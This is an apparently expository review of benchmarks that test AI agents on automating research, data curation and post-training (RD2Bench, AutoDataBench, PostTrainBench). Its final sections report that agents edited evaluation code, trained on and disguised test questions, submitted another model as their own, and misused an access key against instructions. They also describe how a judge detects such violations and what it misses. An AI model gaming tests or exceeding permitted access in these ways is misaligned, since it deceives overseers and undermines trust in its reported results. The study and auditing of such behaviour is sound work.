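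The last finding was that performance became less stable as formulas grew more complex. According to the text, GPT-4's code for "the medium mid_price" ran 18 times out of 20, while its code for "hard alpha_pv" ran only three times. But the results list mid_price as easy, with 16 successes, and contain no formula called alpha_pv. The closest match, alpha_pv_diff, is of medium difficulty and ran every time. The numbers match two other formulas in the paper's first version, so the team seems to have kept the old sentence and changed the names. The remarks about volatility and IndNeutralize also come from the first version, almost unchanged.

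The new results support a weaker form of the finding. GPT-4-turbo's programs ran 81% of the time on easy formulas, 84% on medium ones and 74% on hard ones, a small decline. Mean correlation was similar on easy and medium formulas (0.66 and 0.71) but much lower on hard ones (0.34). Attempts at the same formula also varied a lot. On one hard formula, the best of the 20 programs had a correlation of 1.000, while the average was 0.236. A user without the reference answer could not easily have told which program to keep.

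The text also contradicts the results elsewhere. The text numbers the price data as the second group and the high-frequency data as the third, while the results reverse the two. On the neural networks, the text describes programs from GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models as running at similar rates, but the averages are 60% for GPT-3.5 and 80% or more for the others. It also describes the gap between models as much smaller on networks than on formulas. That was true in the first version, but in the second, the gap in running programs between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 is 17 percentage points on formulas and 23 on networks.

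### Does it help to score the steps together?

RD2Bench requires an agent to extract the method, pick the right data, write correct code and save the result properly. Chen and colleagues argued that testing such abilities separately misses the failures that appear when a task combines them.

GPT-4-turbo's few usable high-frequency programs were nearly all correct, but most of its work on those formulas failed because of the file format. Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.86 on extraction, yet in the first version none of its 220 programs for the formulas ran, so its extraction score was a poor guide to whether it could implement them.

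But RD2Bench only partly follows its own argument. It scores extraction and implementation separately and supplies the formula for the implementation step, so a mistake in reading the report never affects the program. The last three abilities share a single score, so a low correlation doesn't show which one failed. Chen and colleagues had to read the code to learn that GPT-4 was choosing the wrong column.

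### Does difficulty filter out shortcuts?

A model can do well on a test for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise dogs by the grass around them. They argue that RD2Bench excludes such models because its tasks are too difficult and varied to solve without following the actual logic of a method.

The confusion over volume and volatility is some evidence in their favour, because picking a column for its similar description is a shortcut, and it led to a low score. But difficulty also lowers the scores of models that take no shortcuts, such as one that understands the formula but mislabels its file. To show that the benchmark distinguishes shortcuts from other causes of low scores, the team would have had to test a model known to rely on shortcuts or change the tasks so that a shortcut stopped working, and neither version describes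 such a test.

A model could also score well on the neural networks without understanding the paper's description. The reference code uses PyTorch Geometric, a public library that includes ready-made versions of the networks and layers, and the prompt instructs the model to use the same library. The model could import the finished layer, which the prompt doesn't forbid, or reproduce library code it may have memorised during training.

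### When the reference answer is wrong

A benchmark that compares programs with reference code depends on that code being correct. RD-Agent's guide includes a sample entry for PB_ROE in which the formula and the code disagree. The formula ranks companies by P/B, the price divided by the book value, but the code ranks them by B/P, which reverses the order.

The formula and the code give uncorrelated values whenever both rankings cover the same companies without ties. Suppose three companies rank 1, 2 and 3 on P/B and 2, 1 and 3 on return on equity. The formula gives −1, 1 and 0. Their ranks on B/P are 3, 2 and 1, so the code gives 1, 1 and −2, and the correlation between the two sets of values is zero. In general, if *a* and *b* are the ranks on P/B and return on equity, the formula gives *a − b* and the code gives *−a − b* plus a constant. Their covariance is *Var(b) − Var(a)*, which is zero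 because both rankings contain the same numbers.

A program that followed the formula exactly would therefore appear to fail completely. In the benchmark's results, GPT-4-turbo's best programs for two variants of PB_ROE had a correlation of 1.000. If the benchmark used the same code as the sample, those programs must have used the B/P column unchanged. The sample entry also lists PB_ROE as a hard formula based on high-frequency data, while the results list it as an easy one based on company accounts. This faulty entry is a reason to doubt that a low score always means a bad program, though it doesn't discredit the other 26 formulas.

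### How open-ended was it?

RD2Bench used real data and real research methods, but it was not open-ended. In the notation of the 2023 paper by Yang, Yang and colleagues, the model only had to carry out an action that someone else had chosen. It didn't choose a direction, compare methods or decide whether a result was worth pursuing. Every task had a reference answer, and the model couldn't revise its approach after seeing a result because the attempts were independent.

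Reports sometimes name a method without defining it, and Chen and colleagues encouraged models to work out a plausible definition in such cases, hoping to foster creativity. The first version also had a fourth difficulty level for new factors, labelled "discovery", with two formulas. The second version's results omit that level, and neither version reports a score for definitions that a model invented.

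### Co-STEER: learning from earlier attempts

In the first version, Chen and colleagues wrote that asking models to reflect on and correct their own work had brought only marginal improvement. A few months later, several of them helped build Co-STEER, an agent that keeps a record of what it has learned. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on RD2Bench in *Collaborative Evolving Strategy for Automatic Data-Centric Development*.

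One of Co-STEER's two parts, the implementation agent, writes a program, runs it and receives the error messages along with comments from a language model. When it solves a task, it stores the whole history, including failed attempts and the changes that fixed them. When it later encounters an error, it searches this store for similar errors instead of similar tasks. In one case, an agent kept trying to get a date from a table's index in a way that the software didn't support. The store contained a different task with the same error, and the agent copied the solution.

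The scheduling agent decides which tasks to attempt first. It draws a diagram of how solving one formula could help with another, and it puts off tasks that keep failing. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe RD2Bench as containing, besides the 27 formulas, 13 mistakenly extracted ones that are too vague to implement. The agent had to choose from all 40, which gave it a real decision that the original tests lacked. The decision is modest, because its instructions are to pick the formulas that are easiest to implement, whereas a researcher would also consider which ones are worth having.

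Using GPT-4-turbo, Co-STEER reached a mean correlation of 0.646. Few-shot prompting, which shows the model some worked examples, was the best of five other methods at 0.454. The paper describes the difference as a gain of 44.5%, but it is 42%. The share of programs in the right format also rose, from 43% to 61%.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. One reason is that few-shot prompting came first among the five largely because of file formats. It produced a few usable programs on the high-frequency data, while chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, produced none and received a zero for that group. On the other two kinds of data, chain-of-thought averaged 0.50 and few-shot 0.35.

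The other reason is that plain GPT-4-turbo seems to have done just as well. The text describes 27 test cases, but the detailed results for the rival methods cover only nine formulas, one from each family. On those nine, GPT-4-turbo's results in the RD2Bench paper average 0.680 without any special method, slightly above Co-STEER. This doesn't prove that Co-STEER was useless, because the two papers may have used different prompts or model versions, and Co-STEER did produce more programs that ran and many more in the right format. The correlation also leaves out badly formatted programs, so an agent can lower its average by turning more of its mediocre programs into usable files. But the evidence doesn't establish that Co-STEER's values were more accurate than the model's alone.

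The scheduler's results are mixed as well. Yang, Chen and colleagues compared it with a random order for the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 methods. The scheduler's mean correlation was 24% higher on average, with the largest gain at 20 methods, from 0.532 to 0.792. The random order did slightly better at 15 methods. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of these differences was due to chance.

### What became of the benchmark

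Microsoft later presented RD2Bench and Co-STEER as parts of the same project, RD-Agent, whose benchmark software uses Co-STEER as its default method. Microsoft reported results for later versions of the agent on MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle contests. By 2026 the project had also produced *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, in which agents build whole training pipelines for language models.

Nobody appears to have published RD2Bench results for any model released after 2024. A new test would be quick, since a default run of the software takes about two hours. Today's agents would probably do much better, if only because they can run a program, look at the file it produces and correct the headings. The results would be most informative if researchers also reported value accuracy, gave each model the same number of attempts and checked the reference code first.

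## Holding everything fixed except the training data

RD2Bench could compare a program's output with a reference answer. A training dataset has no reference answer, and two good datasets may have nothing in common. The usual way to score a dataset is to train a model on it and test the model, but the result also depends on the model's size, the training settings and the choice of test. If the designers fix all of these, any change in the score must come from the data or from noise. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, which introduced a benchmark called Curation-Bench, refers to this as the isolation principle and gives the task as a formula:

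*S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(pool)))*, with *|π(pool)| ≤ B*

The pool is the data available at the start. The agent supplies the data policy *π*, an executable rule that turns the pool into a training set. In the phone company example, *π* would be the code that cleans the customer table. The vertical bars count the examples in the training set, and *B* is the largest number the agent may use. *M₀* is the target model before training, *T* is the training procedure and *E* is the evaluation. In the 2023 notation of Yang, Yang and colleagues, the agent controls only *D*, the handling of data.

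Training is random, so the same policy can get a different score each time. If single runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of *√2σ*. Averaging *n* runs of each policy divides this by *√n*. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had an agent search for rules that select text for a language model's initial training. It trained four copies of a small model on each selection, changing only the random seed, which halves the noise from training.

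These controls matter because gains can be tiny. When the team later compared its best rule with random selection over three runs each, the small model's score for predicting unseen text improved from 0.9484 to 0.9475 bits per byte (lower is better). The standard deviation between runs was 0.0002 or less, so the gain was detectable, but a single noisier run could have hidden it.

### From submitted datasets to agents that iterate

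In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) fixed the training code and let participants compete on the choice of data, whereas machine learning competitions usually fix the dataset and let participants compete on algorithms. The researchers collected 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants chose a subset, and the standard code used it to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Each trained model was then scored on 38 tests. The competition had four scales, with a training run taking 4 GPU hours at the smallest and about 40,000 at the largest.

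The designers fixed the number of examples the model sees during training. They let the size of the dataset vary because how much data to keep is an important choice. At the largest scale, a model trained on 6.4 billion pairs sees each pair twice, and one trained on 3.2 billion sees each four times.

The best subset the team made contained 1.4 billion pairs, or 11% of the pool. A model trained on it reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the whole pool. OpenAI's original CLIP model had reached 75.5% with the same training procedure and amount of computation. Gadre and colleagues also removed near-copies of test images from the pool and planned to keep three test sets secret for a year, an early form of hidden evaluation.

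*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) extended the approach to language models. In both benchmarks, participants submit a finished dataset, so the score doesn't show how they arrived at it. Curation-Bench and RSIBench-Data made the search part of the benchmark. An agent submits data, sees the result and tries again within a budget.

### The design of AutoDataBench (Yuan)

Yuan and colleagues applied the principle to three kinds of training. In each run, the agent has one GPU and 24 hours, which must cover its own model calls, data processing, training and evaluation. It may complete at most 20 rounds of training and evaluation. Across all rounds, it may submit at most ten times as many examples as one round allows, which is enough for ten full-sized rounds or up to 20 smaller ones. Every round starts again from the same target model.

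The prompt forbids the agent from processing the dataset example by example, because real training sets can contain millions of examples and it would cost too much for an expensive model to read them all. The agent has to write code or use two small helper models, one that generates text and one that measures how similar two texts are. The ban also narrows what the benchmark measures, since the model under test plans the work but the same weak helpers do much of the reading and writing for every agent.

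Seven language models ran in the same scaffold, three times on each task. The table gives the range of their average scores on the visible tests and the hidden evaluations.

| Task | Test | Baseline | Seven agents | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Visible | 70.5 | 80.8–82.0 | 81.7 |
| | Hidden | 55.2 | 57.3–59.4 | 60.2 |
| Retrieval | Visible | 34.4 | 36.2–40.5 | 40.6 |
| | Hidden | 31.1 | 26.2–30.2 | 34.8 |
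| Knowledge | Visible | 39.1 | 48.4–60.6 | 48.4 |
| | Hidden | 47.8 | 47.2–50.4 | 48.6 |

The baseline and the expert mean something different in each task, which affects how impressive the agents' scores are.

### Repairing a corrupted dataset

In the tool-use task, the target model learns to call functions. Given a request such as "What will the weather be in Oslo tomorrow?" and a list of tools, it has to call the right function with the right arguments, or make no call if none of the tools fits. Yuan and colleagues took 40,001 training examples and damaged 16,877 of them (42%) with seven kinds of error. The agent isn't told which examples are damaged, and it may submit up to 16,000 examples.

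Some errors are visible in the format, such as a missing argument or a number stored as text. Others leave the example well-formed but wrong, for instance by replacing Oslo with another city in the function call but not in the request. A format check can't catch these, so the agent needs a way to compare requests with calls at scale.

The pool still contains 23,124 undamaged examples, more than the agent can use. An agent could therefore do well by filtering alone if it found enough undamaged examples in each of the five categories. Some agents did repair examples. GLM-5.2, for example, converted numbers stored as text back into numbers but did not convert identifiers that only looked like numbers.

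On the visible test, the agents recovered almost all of the performance lost to the damage in the data pool. The baseline is a random selection from the damaged pool, and the expert reference is a selection from the original pool after basic checks. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' performance because each agent's score is its best from about ten attempts on the same 2,000 questions.

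The agents did less well on the hidden test, a public function-calling benchmark named BFCL. They closed at least 93% of the gap between baseline and expert on the visible test, but between 41% and 84% on the hidden one, where only one of the 21 runs beat the expert. The repairs carried over to new material, but part of the gain on the visible test was specific to that test, which had guided the search.

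### Organising examples for retrieval

The second task trains an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Training moves a question's numbers closer to those of the passage that answers it and further from those of wrong passages. The most useful wrong passages are "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't answer the question. A passage about the population of Sydney is a hard negative for a question about the capital of Australia.

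The agent receives about 818,000 questions with correct passages but no hard negatives. It has to find the hard negatives itself, without including passages that do answer the question. It also decides how much to take from each source, with a limit of 600,000 pairs per round. The visible score averages five retrieval tests related to the training sources, and the hidden score averages five others, on subjects such as Covid research and Unix support.

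On the visible tests, the best agents came within a fraction of a point of the expert, who used the same general approach of mining hard negatives and reorganising the data. On the hidden tests, every agent's average was well below the expert's 34.8. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that gap, but it is more striking that all seven agents also averaged less than the baseline, a random selection of pairs with no hard negatives, which scored 31.1. Only three of the 21 runs beat it. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest average on the visible tests and the lowest on the hidden tests, where it scored five points below random selection.

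After many hours of work, most agents had produced training data that was worse than a random sample for anything except the visible tests. Hard negatives alone can't explain this, because the expert also used them and improved on both sets of tests. A more likely explanation is that the agents tailored their mix of sources and negatives to the five tests they could see, though the experiments don't establish this. Doing so would have been consistent with their task, which was to raise the visible score.

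Under the isolation principle, training settings stay fixed, so any change in score comes from the data. But a change that helps on one test can hurt on another, and the principle does not separate the effects of individual data decisions. In its best retrieval run, Qwen-3.8-Max began at 31.2, rose to 34.2 after mining negatives, and fell to 32.7 after a helper model judged which passages were relevant. It then revised the mixture, dataset size and number of negatives, and reached 41.7. This sequence does not show how much each revision contributed.

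Gains from agents' data choices can carry over to hidden tests. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also kept the training procedure and evaluation fixed and had agents choose examples for a model learning mathematics. On four hidden mathematics tests, the model solved 65.6% of problems at least once in repeated tries, compared with 59.7% after training on a random subset. Those tests resemble the visible one, a mathematics competition from an earlier year, whereas the hidden retrieval tests cover different subjects. How well a gain carries over probably depends a lot on how similar the hidden test is to the visible one. Even in this study, later gains on the visible test did not always bring gains on the hidden ones.

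### Teaching a model what happened after 1930

The target model in the third task is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931. The agent receives Wikipedia summaries of later people and events and turns them into up to 10,000 examples, each with a supporting passage *c*, a question *q* and an answer *y*.

Training uses two copies of Talkie. The teacher reads the passage and the question, and the student reads only the question. At each position *t* in the answer, both see the preceding words of the answer and assign a probability to every possible next word:

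*Pₜ = teacher(· | c, q, y before t)*

*Qₜ = student(· | q, y before t)*

Training changes the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

*KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) = Σ Pₜ(w) log[Pₜ(w) / Qₜ(w)]*, summed over all words *w*

Suppose the question is who first walked on the Moon. The teacher, which has a passage about Apollo 11 in its context, might give "Neil" a probability of 0.9, while the student, which doesn't have the passage, gives it 0.001. Training raises the student's probability until the student can answer without the passage.

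The visible test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. Talkie is poor at following instructions, so the evaluation takes the option it gives the highest probability as its answer instead of having it write one. The hidden test covers facts from before 1930, to check whether the new training has erased old knowledge.

The agents did best on this task. Untrained Talkie scored 39.1, and training on the expert's dataset raised its score to 48.4. The agents' average scores ranged from 48.4 to 60.6, and 18 of their 21 runs beat the expert. The best agent, Kimi-3, gained 2.6 points in one run by replacing up to ten different questions per source with five questions and a paraphrase of each.

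Calling the human method "expert" overstates it, though. It selected material with keywords and rules, whereas the agents had a language model to help them write examples. The result shows that examples written with a language model can beat rule-based extraction, but a person with the same help might have done as well as the agents.

Old knowledge mostly survived, with hidden averages close to untrained Talkie's 47.8, although one run fell to 41.9. Unlike the other two hidden tests, this one measures forgetting. It can't show whether the agents' choices suited the 1,000 visible questions better than they suited other facts from the same decades. Checking that would take a second set of questions about the period after 1930.

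### Predicting the effect of a change

An agent can improve a dataset by trial and error without understanding why a change works. To look for that understanding, Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-3 once more on each task. After the first round, each agent had to record a predicted score, an uncertainty range and a short justification before each training run.

The predictions broadly followed the actual scores and generally improved after the early rounds. They were most accurate in retrieval, where the average error was 0.64 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 1.55 for Kimi-3.

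These errors are hard to judge because Yuan and colleagues don't report a simple forecast for comparison. In GPT-5.6-Sol's three ordinary retrieval runs, the score rose by a net 0.4 to 0.5 points per round, so always predicting a slight improvement over the last round might have given an error close to 0.64 without any knowledge of the data. A more demanding test would have the agent rank several proposed changes before training on any of them, because knowing that scores generally rise wouldn't help it rank them.

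Making predictions may also have lowered scores. In four of the six cases, the best score with predictions was below the same model's average without them. The largest drops were in the knowledge task, from 54.1 to 47.5 for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 60.6 to 48.9 for Kimi-3. Each of these scores was lower than all three of that model's runs without predictions. If predictions made no difference, each would have a one in four chance of being the lowest of the model's four runs, and both would be lowest one time in 16. But these are the two worst of six cases, which makes a result like this more likely to turn up by chance, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

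### What a fixed recipe hides

A serious objection to the isolation principle is that data and training settings interact. The best dataset under some settings may not be the best under others, and a laboratory that adopted a new dataset would normally adjust its settings to suit it.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DCLM, the dataset from DataComp-LM, to demonstrate the problem. They trained a small model on DCLM and another on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset was better at one ordinary learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model), but the version with fewer duplicates was better at a slightly higher rate that was also an ordinary choice.

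They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If *η* is the learning rate, the change in the model's error on a validation set is roughly:

*Δ ≈ −ηg + ½η²h*

Here *g* measures how closely the direction in which the data push the model matches the one that reduces the error. The term with *h* reflects the curvature of the error, which can make a large step overshoot. Suppose dataset A has *g* = 1 and *h* = 4, while dataset B has *g* = 0.8 and *h* = 1. A reduces the error more at a learning rate of 0.1 (0.080 versus 0.075), but B reduces it more at 0.2 (0.14 versus 0.12).

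Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge each dataset under the settings that suit it best. In the notation above, with *λ* for the training settings, the score would become:

*S\*(π) = max over λ of E(T_λ(M₀, π(pool)))*

The best choice of data also depends on the amount of training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticises earlier filtering methods for setting thresholds without considering how much computation training will use. At DataComp's smallest scale, for example, keeping the 30% of pairs whose captions best matched their images gave an average of 0.173 over the 38 tests, and adding a filter on image content lowered it to 0.144. At the largest scale, the same addition raised the average from 0.650 to 0.663. The text-selection rule from *AutoData* also lost its small advantage in predicting unseen text when Meng and colleagues moved from a 125-million-parameter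 model to a 1.3-billion-parameter one, though it still scored slightly higher on 22 language tasks.

Some evidence suggests that rankings are usually stable, which supports isolating the data. Gadre and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between DataComp's scales, and changing the batch size or the number of training steps barely affected the order of the filtering methods. This answers only part of the objection, because Wang and colleagues also found rankings fairly stable across batch sizes but found that they changed with the learning rate.

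Researchers have tried three ways around the problem:

- **A very low learning rate.** Wang and colleagues trained small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, which makes the *η²* term negligible. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with that of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. They tested this on initial training, and it may not work for fine-tuning, where such small steps could leave the target model almost unchanged.
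- **The same tuning for everyone.** Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Improvement*, picked the learning rate and the length of training separately for each dataset, using the same procedure and a separate set of development questions. This comes close to *S\**, but every dataset needs several training runs.
- **Some control for the agent.** In RSIBench-Data, Meng and colleagues let the agent choose a few approved training settings along with the data. They acknowledge that their comparison is therefore not one of data alone.

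How much the objection matters depends on how the score is used. All the agents in AutoDataBench (Yuan) face the same training recipe and can adapt their data to it, so the benchmark compares them fairly on that skill. But the winning dataset isn't necessarily the best one in general, and anyone who wants to use it with other settings would have to retest it.

The amount of experimentation also varies, even with the other parts fixed. The 24 hours include the time the agent's own model takes to respond, and the number of completed rounds ranged from 3 to 19. A slow agent may therefore score lower than a faster one with equally good ideas about data.

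### What remains open, and searching the web for data

Fixing the recipe removes many decisions, but the agent must still work out what is wrong with the data and which remedy to try. It decides how many examples to use, whether to filter, repair or write them, how to instruct the helper models, and whether to use its budget on a few large experiments or many small ones. The agent doesn't choose the goal, the target model or the sources, so its task is still much narrower than a research team's.

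A wider version of the task also lets the agent look for data sources. DataComp had a similar second track for people, who could bring any data that didn't overlap with the tests. At the second-largest scale, adding four outside datasets to a filtered pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the task to an agent that keeps the learning algorithm fixed and searches the web for data. The agent then has to build the pool in the formula itself, and the main limit is time or computation instead of a number of examples.

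Du and colleagues give two reasons why this is harder. Nobody can list all the possible sources in advance, and an agent often can't tell how valuable a source is until it has cleaned the data and trained on it. Datasets may also have unclear licences, and they use different formats and labels, so an agent may have to write a converter before it can find out whether a source is useful.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested how much an agent gains from a good dataset search. Their system, AgenticDS, looks for datasets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and uses a language model to check each candidate against the request. They took up to 2,000 examples from each of the top five results and fine-tuned three models for mathematics, programming and medicine. The average score was 43.5 without fine-tuning, 49.8 with data from a conventional search and 52.8 with data from AgenticDS.

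A more relevant dataset did not always train a better model. Over 200 search requests, the general-purpose agent Claude Code, running on GLM-5.2, ranked relevant datasets higher than the conventional search did (0.517 against 0.489 on a scale from 0 to 1). But models trained on the datasets it found averaged 49.3, slightly below the 49.8 for the conventional search. That difference is too small to conclude that the agent's datasets were worse, particularly as the training experiment used only one request per subject, but the agent's better search brought no visible benefit. In medicine, fine-tuning on the conventional search's results lowered accuracy on one set of exam questions from 51.4% to 49.4%. Researchers can tell from a dataset's description that it is about medicine, but they have to train a particular model on it to find out whether that model learns anything useful.

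## Letting the agent control the whole training process

An engineer improving a language model chooses the data, training method and settings, and may change all three at once. Benchmarks that hold everything but the data fixed don't allow this. PostTrainBench lets the agent decide almost everything about how to train the target model.

### The task

The benchmark covers post-training, the stage after initial training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Each run pairs one target model with one test. The four target models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, where the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The seven tests are AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic), GPQA (graduate-level science), HumanEval (programming), BFCL (function calling), a creative writing test from ArenaHard and an easy set of medical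 conversations from HealthBench.

For each of the 28 combinations, the agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, with unrestricted internet access. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It can score its checkpoints on the test itself as often as time allows. The rules forbid it from training on the test's questions or answers, changing the evaluation code, or fine-tuning any model other than the assigned one.

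### How the total score works

Rank and colleagues average the results on each test over the four target models and then combine the seven averages. They base the weights on the gap between the untrained models' average, *bᵢ*, and the average of the official versions, *oᵢ*, which the models' own developers tuned to follow instructions:

*wᵢ = [1 / (oᵢ − bᵢ)] / Σⱼ [1 / (oⱼ − bⱼ)]*

The total score gives more weight to tests on which the developers gained less, so closing the whole gap between the untrained and official models on any one test adds the same 6.2 points. AIME and GPQA each make up more than a fifth of the total, while BFCL makes up 7%. The untrained models score 7.5 in total and the official ones score 51.1, so an agent that scores 23.2 has closed an average of 36% of the gap per test.

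The first part of that gap is easy to close, because the untrained models often know an answer but write it in the wrong format. On GPQA, they average 8.5%, while random guessing would score 25%. An agent that only taught them to guess in the right format would add 3.7 points to its total. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises the untrained models' total to 18.1. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily.

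### The results of March 2026

The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Only five of the 22 agents beat the 18.1% achieved by providing worked examples without any training. In the abstract of the later conference version by Rank and colleagues, the best agent's score is 27.9%.

Agents made little use of their freedom to choose a method. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the target model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the target model for correct answers, and always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents put most of their effort into the data and settings, so even this benchmark largely tests data work. Many agents also stopped long before the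 ten-hour limit.

In three cases, an agent did better than the official model:

| Target model and test | Agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B on BFCL | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B on BFCL | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B on GPQA | 33% | 31% |

The function-calling results are impressive for ten hours on one GPU, since official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours. But the developers were building general assistants, while the agent could sacrifice every other skill to do well on one test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which achieved the 89%, also trained on BFCL's test questions in some of its other runs. Chance could easily explain the GPQA gain that Rank and colleagues call substantial, because GPQA has only 448 questions and each score has a standard error of about two points.

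### Scores by November 2026

Two papers from November 2026 report much higher scores. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents, all running on the model GLM-5.2. One agent lists possible training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. The others propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result. The system scored 39.0%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the best general-purpose agent in the comparison.

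| Test | Weight | Untrained | Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol | *TrainExplorer* | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench | 0.18 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
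| BFCL | 0.07 | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The best agents used to close about a third of the gap and now close 72% of it, much more than formatting alone could explain. They now beat the official models' average on function calling and come close on school arithmetic, but they remain far behind on competition mathematics and creative writing.

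In the other paper, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically for this work. They built 281 practice tasks, mainly from published research. They then had stronger models attempt the tasks and kept the successful, well-conducted attempts as training examples. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, from 13.1% to 30.0%. In the same setup, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%.

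Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Gao and colleagues used a weaker GPU but gave every agent extra written guidance and a store of downloaded datasets. GPT-5.5 did about as well with this setup as in its official run (27.2%). GPT-5.4 scored 26.2%, compared with 19.0% in the official results that *TrainExplorer* lists. The setup may have raised GPT-5.4's score by about seven points while barely changing GPT-5.5's.

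Some of the recent gains may also come from having a larger model write the example answers. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in ten of its 28 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The rules allow it when the larger model runs locally. This is a sensible way to produce training data, but part of the score then reflects the larger model's ability.

### How agents cheated

In early trials, one agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and another downloaded an official model instead of training its own. Rank and colleagues then made the rules more explicit and added a judge to look for violations. Agents still broke the rules, often after acknowledging them.

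Most violations involved training on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test exercises into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to recognise. It also used a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval. This kind of contamination can happen by accident, as can the mistake GPT-5.1 Codex Max made repeatedly on BFCL, where the files labelled "train" on a public website hold the test questions.

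Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting the official version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own attempts to train the model had produced only garbage. It disclosed this in a note in its code.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI access key to generate training data without permission. The evaluation script needed the key because another model grades the writing and medical tests, and the instructions restricted the key to that purpose. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it could not use the key to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the restriction was no longer in the text the model could see.

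### What a violation does to the score

The judge is another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex, which reads the code from each run and decides whether the agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model. It must treat unclear cases as contamination. A flagged run receives the untrained model's score.

A violation that the judge misses can raise an agent's score substantially. An agent that got one of the four target models to memorise GPQA completely would add about five points to its total, as much as the gap between first and sixth place in March. A flagged run scores no worse than a run that achieved nothing, so cheating can't lower the score of an agent whose honest attempts have all failed.

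In a later group of agents, the judge raised 23 flags, 12 of them for Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, because the best agent was also flagged most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

Cheating is also hard to distinguish from good research here. Opus 4.6 examined which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to address those failures. Rank and colleagues list this as contamination, although the judge's instructions allow agents to look at the questions. A data-centric researcher should study a model's failures and fix them through the data, but PostTrainBench has no separate development questions, so agents can only study failures on the test that decides their score.

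### Comparing the safeguards

An audit of the code or data can catch copying, but how well it works depends on what it checks. The judge's two questions, about data and models, did not cover misuse of the key. PostTrainBench added a separate judge for that in a September 2026 version. DataMaster, the data-search agent from Du and colleagues, blocks web pages associated with the tests, removes exact copies of test questions and records where each example came from. A check of 7,479 training examples for GPQA found no exact or near copies. Removing exact copies would not have caught the renamed functions, though a search for near copies might have. Neither method would reliably catch a question that an agent had completely reworded.

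Running the evaluation on a separate service prevents other kinds of cheating. If the agent can only submit a checkpoint and receive a score, it can't edit the evaluation code or misuse a key. It could still submit someone else's model. Benchmarks in which the agent submits only data prevent this too, because the designers train the model. Under either arrangement, the agent can still include test questions in the training data if it finds them online.

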